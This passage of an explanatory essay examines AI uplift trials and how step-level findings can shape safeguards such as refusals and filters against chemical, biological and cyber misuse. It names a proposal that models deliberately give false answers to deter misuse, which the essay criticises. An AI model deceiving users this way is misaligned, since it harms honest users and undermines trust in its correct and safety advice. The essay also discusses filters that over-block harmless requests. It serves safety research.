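Evidence that seems to support an explanation can count against it. The repairer's complaint about the chatbot may do so, because people's accounts of what influenced them are often unreliable. People who soldered badly may blame the chatbot more often than people it misled, who may never have noticed the error. If so, the complaint makes the wrong instruction a less likely cause. Researchers must also avoid counting evidence twice, as they would if they treated a chat log and a screen recording of the same message as independent reasons to believe that the message caused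 the failure.

Missing evidence needs similar care. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for people who evaluate higher education programmes, uses the example of feeling for change in a pocket. Finding none is strong evidence that the pocket is empty. Finding no trace of something in a complete chat log is similarly strong evidence, but finding no trace of it in the repairer's handwritten notes is weaker evidence, because people leave a lot out of their notes.

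Estimating uplift requires a comparison with people who had no AI, even when the explanation of one failure is fully convincing. Without the chatbot, the repairer might have found the same wrong advice on a forum, or might never have found the faulty capacitor.

### Process evaluations in medicine

Medical researchers often run a *process evaluation* alongside a trial to study how people delivered and used the treatment. *Process evaluation of complex interventions* (Moore, Audrey and colleagues, 2015) summarises the UK Medical Research Council's guidance, which covers what participants received (implementation), how their responses might produce change (mechanisms), and what in their surroundings helped or hindered (context). In an uplift trial, researchers might ask whether people used the AI, whether its answers changed what they did, and whether faulty equipment or a short deadline hindered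 them.

A process evaluation helped explain the null result of the EPOCH trial, which tested a programme to improve the care of people having emergency abdominal surgery. The 93 British hospitals in the trial started the programme in random order, group by group. In 2019 Carol Peden and colleagues reported that about 16% of patients died within 90 days, whether or not their hospital had started the programme.

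Timothy Stephens and colleagues had meanwhile surveyed the clinicians leading the programme and observed the work in six hospitals. The organisers had delivered the training as planned, but many hospitals had changed only part of their care. The programme covered 37 parts of a patient's care, but there were only 11 that more than half of respondents reported trying to improve. The clinicians often had little time and few resources for the work.

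The null result is therefore good evidence about the programme as hospitals used it, but much weaker evidence about the care it recommended. The process evaluation does not show that full adoption would have saved lives either. Testing that would take another trial. Similarly, an uplift trial in which people barely used the AI would not show how much the AI could help someone who used it well.

### Hindsight and memorable cases

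Researchers can easily find an explanation once they know the result. A researcher who knows that AI did not help can search the transcripts for bad advice, and most long transcripts will contain some. If the AI arm had done better, the researcher could have found plenty of good advice in the same transcripts to explain the success. In its guidance, the Medical Research Council therefore asks researchers to report whether they analysed their process data before or after they knew the trial's result.

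Rodriguez and colleagues already knew the result of the Active Site trial when they tried to explain it from the chat transcripts. Their finding that the AI systems often gave wrong advice is valuable, but the frequency of errors is not enough to explain a failure. Researchers also have to examine the successes as closely as the failures. If 60% of failed radio repairs involved a wrong instruction and 60% of successful ones did too, wrong instructions would be a poor explanation of who failed.

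Researchers also need new evidence when they revise an explanation that has failed a test. If the log contains no wrong instruction, they might suggest instead that the repairer misread a correct one. That could be true, but it would need its own support, such as a later message in which the repairer repeats the misreading. According to TASO, the more researchers change a hypothesis to fit contrary evidence, the more important it is to derive new predictions from it and test them.

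Memorable cases can also get more attention than they deserve. In the Los Alamos pilot, a chatbot told people to press red buttons that did not exist. Readers will remember this error partly because it is absurd, but an answer that leaves out a waiting time could ruin more attempts without anyone noticing. Researchers may also prefer to describe participants who talk freely and fail in interesting ways. Choosing cases at random, as Bean and colleagues did with their 30 medical conversations, prevents this selection, although a small random sample can easily miss a rare error.

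### Rich description or strict tests

Uplift researchers disagree about how much to rely on observation. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation and the outcome is so hard to measure. They prefer to record the number and type of mistakes in each part of a procedure and whether people finish it in time. They also want several observers to take notes independently, and they call these observations a "co-equal outcome" alongside the numbers. They think regulators and designers currently need to understand how AI changes what people do more than they need a yes-or-no answer.

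*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines, including a P value below 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, a tenth of the usual threshold. It recommends this stricter threshold because early studies set precedents for a young field and researchers have many opportunities to choose an analysis that favours the result they want. Looser thresholds may be acceptable for direct repeats of earlier studies and for very large preregistered ones. The paper also recommends that researchers register their main outcome and planned analyses before collecting data, and report any departures from the plan.

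The Los Alamos pilot could not have met this standard of P < 0.005. With five people in each group, even five successes with AI and none without it would give a P value of about 0.008 on a two-sided test. A larger trial with an 80% chance of detecting a given effect at the usual threshold would have only about a 50% chance at 0.005, and would need about 70% more participants to get back to 80%.

Statistical tests judge whether a gap between groups is larger than differences between people would produce by chance, so those differences are a poor reason to abandon the tests. A better argument for describing individual cases is that a tiny study can reveal errors nobody had thought to measure, even though it cannot settle whether a gap is due to chance. But companies also face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a new model needs stronger protections.

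The strict threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed effects, and in research on dangerous abilities a missed effect may be the worse mistake. The guidelines partly allow for this by asking researchers to treat P values as a matter of degree, describe weaker results as "suggestive" and report the size of every effect with its confidence interval. A trial that estimated a large uplift with a P value of 0.02 would therefore still be a reason for concern. As the paper acknowledges, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

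Describing individual cases also requires enough participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb based on how likely a malicious user would be to give up after a failed attempt. If the chance of giving up is 1%, they would start with at least 100 people in the AI group, to observe uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including anyone who shows that uplift. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

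### What practitioners and reporting standards add

The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed described difficulties with what to measure, what to compare it with and how far the results apply, rather than with statistical estimation. A stricter significance threshold would solve few of these problems. The researchers approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Together, the interviewees discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. The sample was small and mostly American, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so developers may have different concerns.

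One expert pointed out that researchers who study misuse have to limit the routes participants can take "in order to be able to study anything at all". Finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. If participants in a radio trial may only replace single parts, the results will not show whether AI helps people who would replace the whole circuit board. Recording more steps does not solve this problem, because the extra steps all belong to the same route.

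Several experts also favoured measuring parts of a task, and one recommended using more than one measure of performance. The expert who warned about limited routes suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before a study begins, how well its task represents the real one. Recording in advance what they would conclude from each possible result would make an unwelcome result harder to reinterpret.

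*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a similar safeguard. The standard has 28 criteria for how developers report tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Under one of them, developers should state what evidence would have led them to a higher estimate of risk, and whether they had registered this beforehand. A developer that had not registered it can still meet the criterion by saying so. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a full score does not mean that the test itself was good.

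The 28 criteria apply only to benchmarks, but an appendix offers provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Several interviewees described a trade-off between studying a whole procedure and studying particular steps in depth. The appendix advises researchers to disclose how they chose the task and the measurements, and whether they consulted specialists, but it does not recommend one approach over the other.

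### Where the positions are compatible

Each side accepts some of the other's methods. The guidelines also recommend chat logs, screen recordings, interviews and thinking aloud, which researchers should link to the numerical results and use to form hypotheses for later trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues want outcomes that depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement, and they prefer larger studies, other things being equal. They also propose large trials to find exactly where uplift occurs, followed by cheaper tests based on the findings.

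Researchers can also plan process tracing in advance. Under the guidelines, they describe before the trial how they expect AI to help, from the feature people use to the final outcome. They also list ways it might fail and how they would detect each one. They can draw hoop tests from this plan before anyone knows the result. Suppose the organisers of a radio trial expect a chatbot to help by identifying faulty parts. If people with the chatbot repair more radios but identify no more faulty parts, that explanation fails, even though the trial has found a benefit.

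Researchers cannot plan to count errors that nobody has imagined. For example, nobody could think to count references to nonexistent parts until observers saw a chatbot refer to a red button that did not exist. Researchers can report such a discovery as exploratory, then define the error in advance and count it in every log of the next study, including the logs of people who succeeded.

The remaining conflict is largely about money, since the same budget can pay for more participants or for closer observation of fewer. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with complementary designs, which would let researchers include many participants in some studies and observe people closely in others. But the studies must be able to contradict one another. If researchers choose cases because they fit a trial's result, the cases illustrate the result without adding evidence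 for it.

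## What step-level findings add to the design of safeguards

A trial that finds uplift in a dangerous procedure gives a developer a reason to restrict its model, but the overall result does not show which kind of help to restrict. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, add a filter that blocks them, or reserve the full model for vetted users. Any of these can also stop students, doctors and scientists from getting help with ordinary work. Knowing which step the model's help affected may let the developer restrict the model more narrowly.

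### Where a restriction would matter

Suppose a radio club holds a contest in which entrants must build a kit without AI. The company that runs a popular chatbot agrees to withhold help from entrants but wants to keep helping other hobbyists. As before, beginners on their own get soldering right 20% of the time and each of the other four steps 90% of the time. The chatbot raises success at soldering to 40% and makes reading the diagram certain. If the steps are independent, the company's options have these results:

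| Help that the company blocks | Entrants who finish |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Reading the diagram | 26% |
| Soldering | 15% |
| Both | 13% |

Blocking help with soldering removes most of the uplift and limits how many entrants can finish. If only 20% can solder the board without help, no more than 20% can finish, however much a later chatbot helps with the other steps.

A restriction can remove only the help an AI system gives. If the success rate for soldering had stayed at 20% with the chatbot, blocking its soldering advice would have inconvenienced hobbyists without affecting the contest. Soldering would still be the step to retest when a new model came out.

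The trial does not show how many honest people need help at the same step. Suppose 10,000 people ask about soldering, ten of them entrants, and a filter blocks 90% of the entrants and 1% of everyone else. It stops nine entrants and about 100 hobbyists. If the contest kit also has an unusual tuning coil that only 200 people ask about, including the same ten entrants, an equally accurate filter stops nine entrants and about two hobbyists. Blocking help with the coil would burden far fewer hobbyists, but it may have little effect on the contest if entrants can tune the radio without help.

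Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, so that the safeguard acts where AI, user and equipment meet. Students and technicians use the same equipment, so this would affect many honest users. The refusals might not even hinder the people they were meant to stop. For example, the volunteers who looked for a button that did not exist might have done better if the chatbot had refused to answer and they had read the manual.

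### How two developers have used the evidence

Amazon has published a case in which scores for parts of a plan were used in a decision about safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a study in which 527 non-experts planned simulated attacks. Some used only public tools, some had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Specialists scored the parts of each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed.

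Under Amazon's main test, uplift was "material" if any one score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and it appeared both in plans written with AI from the start and in revised ones. The model crossed this threshold in one of the four domains tested. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at "the identified uplift vectors" and updated its content filter. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

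The paper does not explain which scores led to which changes, so readers can't judge whether scoring the parts separately produced a better safeguard than an overall score would have. Its main text also omits the number of participants in the second test. A test with fewer participants is less likely to produce a statistically significant result, so the model could fall below the threshold without becoming less helpful.

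Amazon's rule is cautious in one respect, because help with a single part of a plan can trigger it even if another part still makes the plan fail. But it could miss small gains spread over many parts. Suppose a chatbot raises success at each of five independent steps in building a radio from 60% to 69%. The share of people who finish doubles, from about 8% to 16%. But neither the success rate at any step nor the final rate rises by ten percentage points, so this would not count as material uplift under a rule like Amazon's.

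Anthropic has also collected evidence about steps, but it justifies its safeguards mainly by its models' overall ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists one Anthropic trial in which graders assessed the key steps of a plan, and none by the other six. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year, it introduced stricter protections as a precaution, explaining that it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with a basic scientific education.

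Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a trial in which five teams rated how much the model had helped them at each step. The ratings varied by step, but people often misjudge how much AI has helped them. The card does not link the ratings to particular restrictions. Anthropic instead cites tests by experts, other exercises and the model's general improvement over earlier models.

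Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra filters and limited Mythos 5 to vetted users. When a filter is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead and the app notifies the user. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". It prioritized catching dangerous requests so that it could launch sooner, and planned to later reduce how often the filters blocked harmless requests by mistake.

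A developer can block almost a whole subject without knowing which steps a model helps with, but it needs to know this to decide which blocks to lift first. Step-level results could inform that decision, although a step where an older model gave no measurable help may not be safe to unblock for a newer one.

### Finding the costly stages of cyberattacks

Companies investigate cyberattacks after they happen, so defenders have records of what each stage involved. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses such records. It defines a bottleneck as a stage that requires a lot of the attacker's time, money or expertise, not as one where many people fail. Such stages often have high failure rates too, but a stage can be slow and expensive even when people almost always complete it.

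The DeepMind researchers first studied more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident records, and chose seven typical kinds of attack. To find which stages of an attack are costly, they used records of past attacks and surveyed ten security experts at Google. The experts estimated how many working days and how much money a Google expert of median skill would have needed, without AI, to carry out each stage of 13 major attacks. The researchers then selected tests of the skills needed at the costly stages, to see where a model might make attacks cheaper.

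In a ten-hour radio build, a chatbot that halves six hours of soldering saves three hours, while one that halves a half-hour tuning step saves 15 minutes. A chatbot's high score on a general electronics exam would not reveal this difference. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind similarly criticize cybersecurity tests for producing scores that do not show defenders what to strengthen. Defenders who know which stages take attackers the most effort can also act outside the AI model, for example by improving how they detect intruders at a stage that AI is making easier, or by rehearsing against colleagues who imitate an attacker using AI at that stage.

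The map shows where AI could make a large difference, but not whether it does. No participants carried out the stages with and without AI, and experts estimated the resources each stage took in severe past attacks. The definition of a bottleneck is also broad, covering any stage that takes at least 10% of the total resources. If resources were spread evenly across the framework's seven stages, each would take about 14% and count as a bottleneck.

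The model scores in the paper are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, but a year later the AI agents in RAND's tests solved every challenge they were given. The method can remain useful if someone keeps the map up to date. The DeepMind researchers intend to do this because they expect attackers to change tactics as AI changes the costs.

### Cheaper tests between trials

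Trials with people are too slow to repeat for every new model. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that several organisations could run large trials together to find exactly where and how AI helps. Researchers would then recreate those moments in text, images, audio or video and present them to each new model.

A trial of radio building might show that a chatbot helps most when a beginner sends it a photograph of a bad joint. The benchmark would then pair many such photographs with the beginners' questions, and experienced builders would judge whether a new model's advice would fix the joint. For the Active Site tasks, researchers could check whether newer models still recommend the wrong materials, as the models in the trial often did.

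The human messages in such a benchmark are fixed, so if a new model asked for a clearer photograph, the benchmark could not supply one. It also can't show whether a beginner would understand the advice or follow it, and in the medical study people failed to benefit from much of the models' knowledge. The benchmark covers only the difficulties that people had with earlier models. It could miss a new model that helps in a way nobody in the trial had tried, or a new interface that makes the same model easier to use.

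In the METR post on lessons from the Active Site trial, Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, proposes that developers keep using benchmarks for each release while researchers check those benchmarks with in-depth trials about every six months. Checking them would take several rounds of trials. For example, if one chatbot scores 40% on a soldering benchmark and the next scores 60%, researchers need to see beginners use both before they know whether the higher score means better joints.

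The cost of a trial may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Righetti compares the trial's $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. A benchmark is cheap to repeat, but models often outperform experts on it within months, and then it can no longer help rule out a risk. Letting trial participants use an additional model costs little, although measuring each model's effect separately would require more participants.

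Righetti's plan depends on being able to correct a mistake after release. If a later trial finds uplift, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on copies people have already downloaded. Righetti also excludes cases where the possible harm between trials is too great to accept.

### When to build safeguards

A company that starts building a safeguard only after a trial finds serious uplift may not have one ready when it is needed. Righetti estimates that recent filters for dangerous requests took teams of engineers months to develop. In the METR post, Righetti therefore separates the decision to start building a safeguard from the decision to require that it work reliably. Starting early gives testers time to find weaknesses and customers time to report harmless questions that the filter blocks.

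Results for individual steps can give more warning than a final success rate. Suppose one chatbot makes beginners certain to complete the four easy steps of the radio kit but leaves their success rate at soldering at 20%. The share who finish the kit rises from 13% to 20%, which may not seem urgent. If the next chatbot also raises the soldering rate to 80%, the share who finish rises to 80%. Without the earlier progress on the easy steps, it would have reached only 52%.

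Building a filter usually burdens users less than switching it on, so it makes sense to start building on weaker evidence. The AI arm's small leads at most steps of the Active Site trial could justify starting work on a filter, but would not be a good reason to block thousands of biology students. Righetti also recommends thinking in advance about which results would trigger the filter's use.

### Obstacles that move

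Safeguards built around one step can go out of date. At Los Alamos, the problem of invented buttons seemed to disappear when the model changed, and in software companies, code review became the obstacle once coding got faster. If a developer blocks help only at the steps where an old trial found uplift, a better model may still be able to help with all the others.

In the radio contest, the 20% ceiling would limit the effect of such help as long as entrants needed to solder and could not get equally good advice elsewhere. But a shop might start selling pre-soldered boards, or another company's chatbot might answer the blocked questions. The restriction would then inconvenience the first company's customers and have almost no effect on the contest.

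The value of blocking AI help at a step depends partly on what people could use instead, which a well-chosen comparison arm can take into account. If entrants solder just as well with a printed manual as with AI, a trial that provides the manual will find no uplift at soldering, and the company will have little reason to block help with that step. But the comparison arm may have worse alternatives than people have in real life. Active Site, for example, did not let participants ask questions on forums. If forums would have given the internet arm much of the same help as AI, restricting AI would achieve less than the trial suggests.

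These objections are good reasons to repeat the measurements and to avoid relying on a single block. They don't make the total a better guide, because it can go out of date just as quickly and doesn't show what has changed.

Obstacles that stop beginners may not stop experts. An experienced radio builder doesn't need advice on soldering but may struggle to find a fault that comes and goes. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, while novices may not know what to ask. In the tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise found that people with more scientific expertise got more out of the model.

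In one of those tests, six biologists, three of them experts on plant disease, each worked with an AI specialist to design a way of protecting a crop from disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease expert outperformed all the pairs that had one, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model made up for the missing knowledge. This is plausible but weakly supported, because there were only three pairs of each kind and nobody worked without AI. The exercise therefore does not show that the experts would have been ahead without AI.

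Evidence about experts matters more now than it did when Active Site planned its trial. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's assessment therefore concentrates on whether the models can replace or speed up experts, which a trial with novices can't measure. Trials with experts are harder to run because there are fewer people to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Righetti recommends starting pilot studies now.

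Even an accurate finding about a step does not show that a safeguard placed there will work. The Active Site trial, for example, left the models' filters off. A radio builder who is refused help with soldering might give up, or might find a video that explains it better than the chatbot would have. To learn which outcome is more common, researchers would have to compare people using the restricted model with people using the unrestricted one. They would also have to count the harmless requests that the restriction blocked. Amazon's repeated test addresses the comparison, but its paper gives no figures for the burden on ordinary users.

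### Misleading people instead of refusing

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers may deter misuse better than refusals do. A refusal is easy to recognise, so a determined person may look elsewhere, but someone who believes a false answer may waste time on it.

They describe this as something they observed, but the idea is untested because their main results don't compare models that refused with models that deliberately misled people. It is also unclear how long people would stay misled, since 83.1% of the participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them.

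Deliberately false answers could seriously harm honest users. In the soldering example, the filter wrongly caught about 100 hobbyists for every nine entrants. Hobbyists who were refused help could look for a manual, but those given false instructions might ruin their boards or burn themselves without knowing they had reason to complain. In a laboratory, a false answer could waste months of work or cause an accident. Once people knew that a chatbot sometimes deliberately gave false answers, they would also have reason to doubt its correct ones, including its safety advice.

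Deliberate errors would also make uplift studies harder to interpret. A researcher who found bad advice in a chat log could not tell whether the error was deliberate or the model was incapable of giving better advice, and might wrongly conclude that the model could not help. By contrast, researchers can count visible refusals and notices that an older model has answered.

### Deciding what to publish

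Step-level details that help a developer decide where to place a restriction could also show someone with bad intentions where a model's advice is most useful. Researchers have dealt with this risk in several ways.

An ethics board approved the Active Site trial, but such boards mainly protect participants. Hong and colleagues therefore also consulted advisers with expertise in biosecurity, virology and national security, who assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. The advisers included one representative from each of two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Funders had no authority over the trial's design, but outside readers may still want to know that the Forum's representative helped decide whether to publish.

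Zhang and colleagues left out operational detail and published combined results. They acknowledge that their findings could draw attention to what AI makes possible, but argue that concealing them would hold back the development of safeguards. The Los Alamos researchers chose a harmless procedure, so they could describe it in full.

Amazon added its safeguards and repeated the test before releasing the model widely. This resembles fixing a software flaw before announcing it, but the safeguards protect only Amazon's own model. If another company's model gives the same help, someone with access to that model could still use the published details.

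Leaving out details also has drawbacks. If researchers report only that AI helped with one unnamed part of a plan, other developers have little to act on, and outside researchers can't check whether the safeguard fits the finding. Researchers could give the full results privately to governments and developers, but everyone else would then have to trust the people who had seen them, as readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic already do.

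Harmless substitute tasks let researchers publish much more, but the evidence that a substitute has the same obstacles as the dangerous procedure may be too sensitive to publish.
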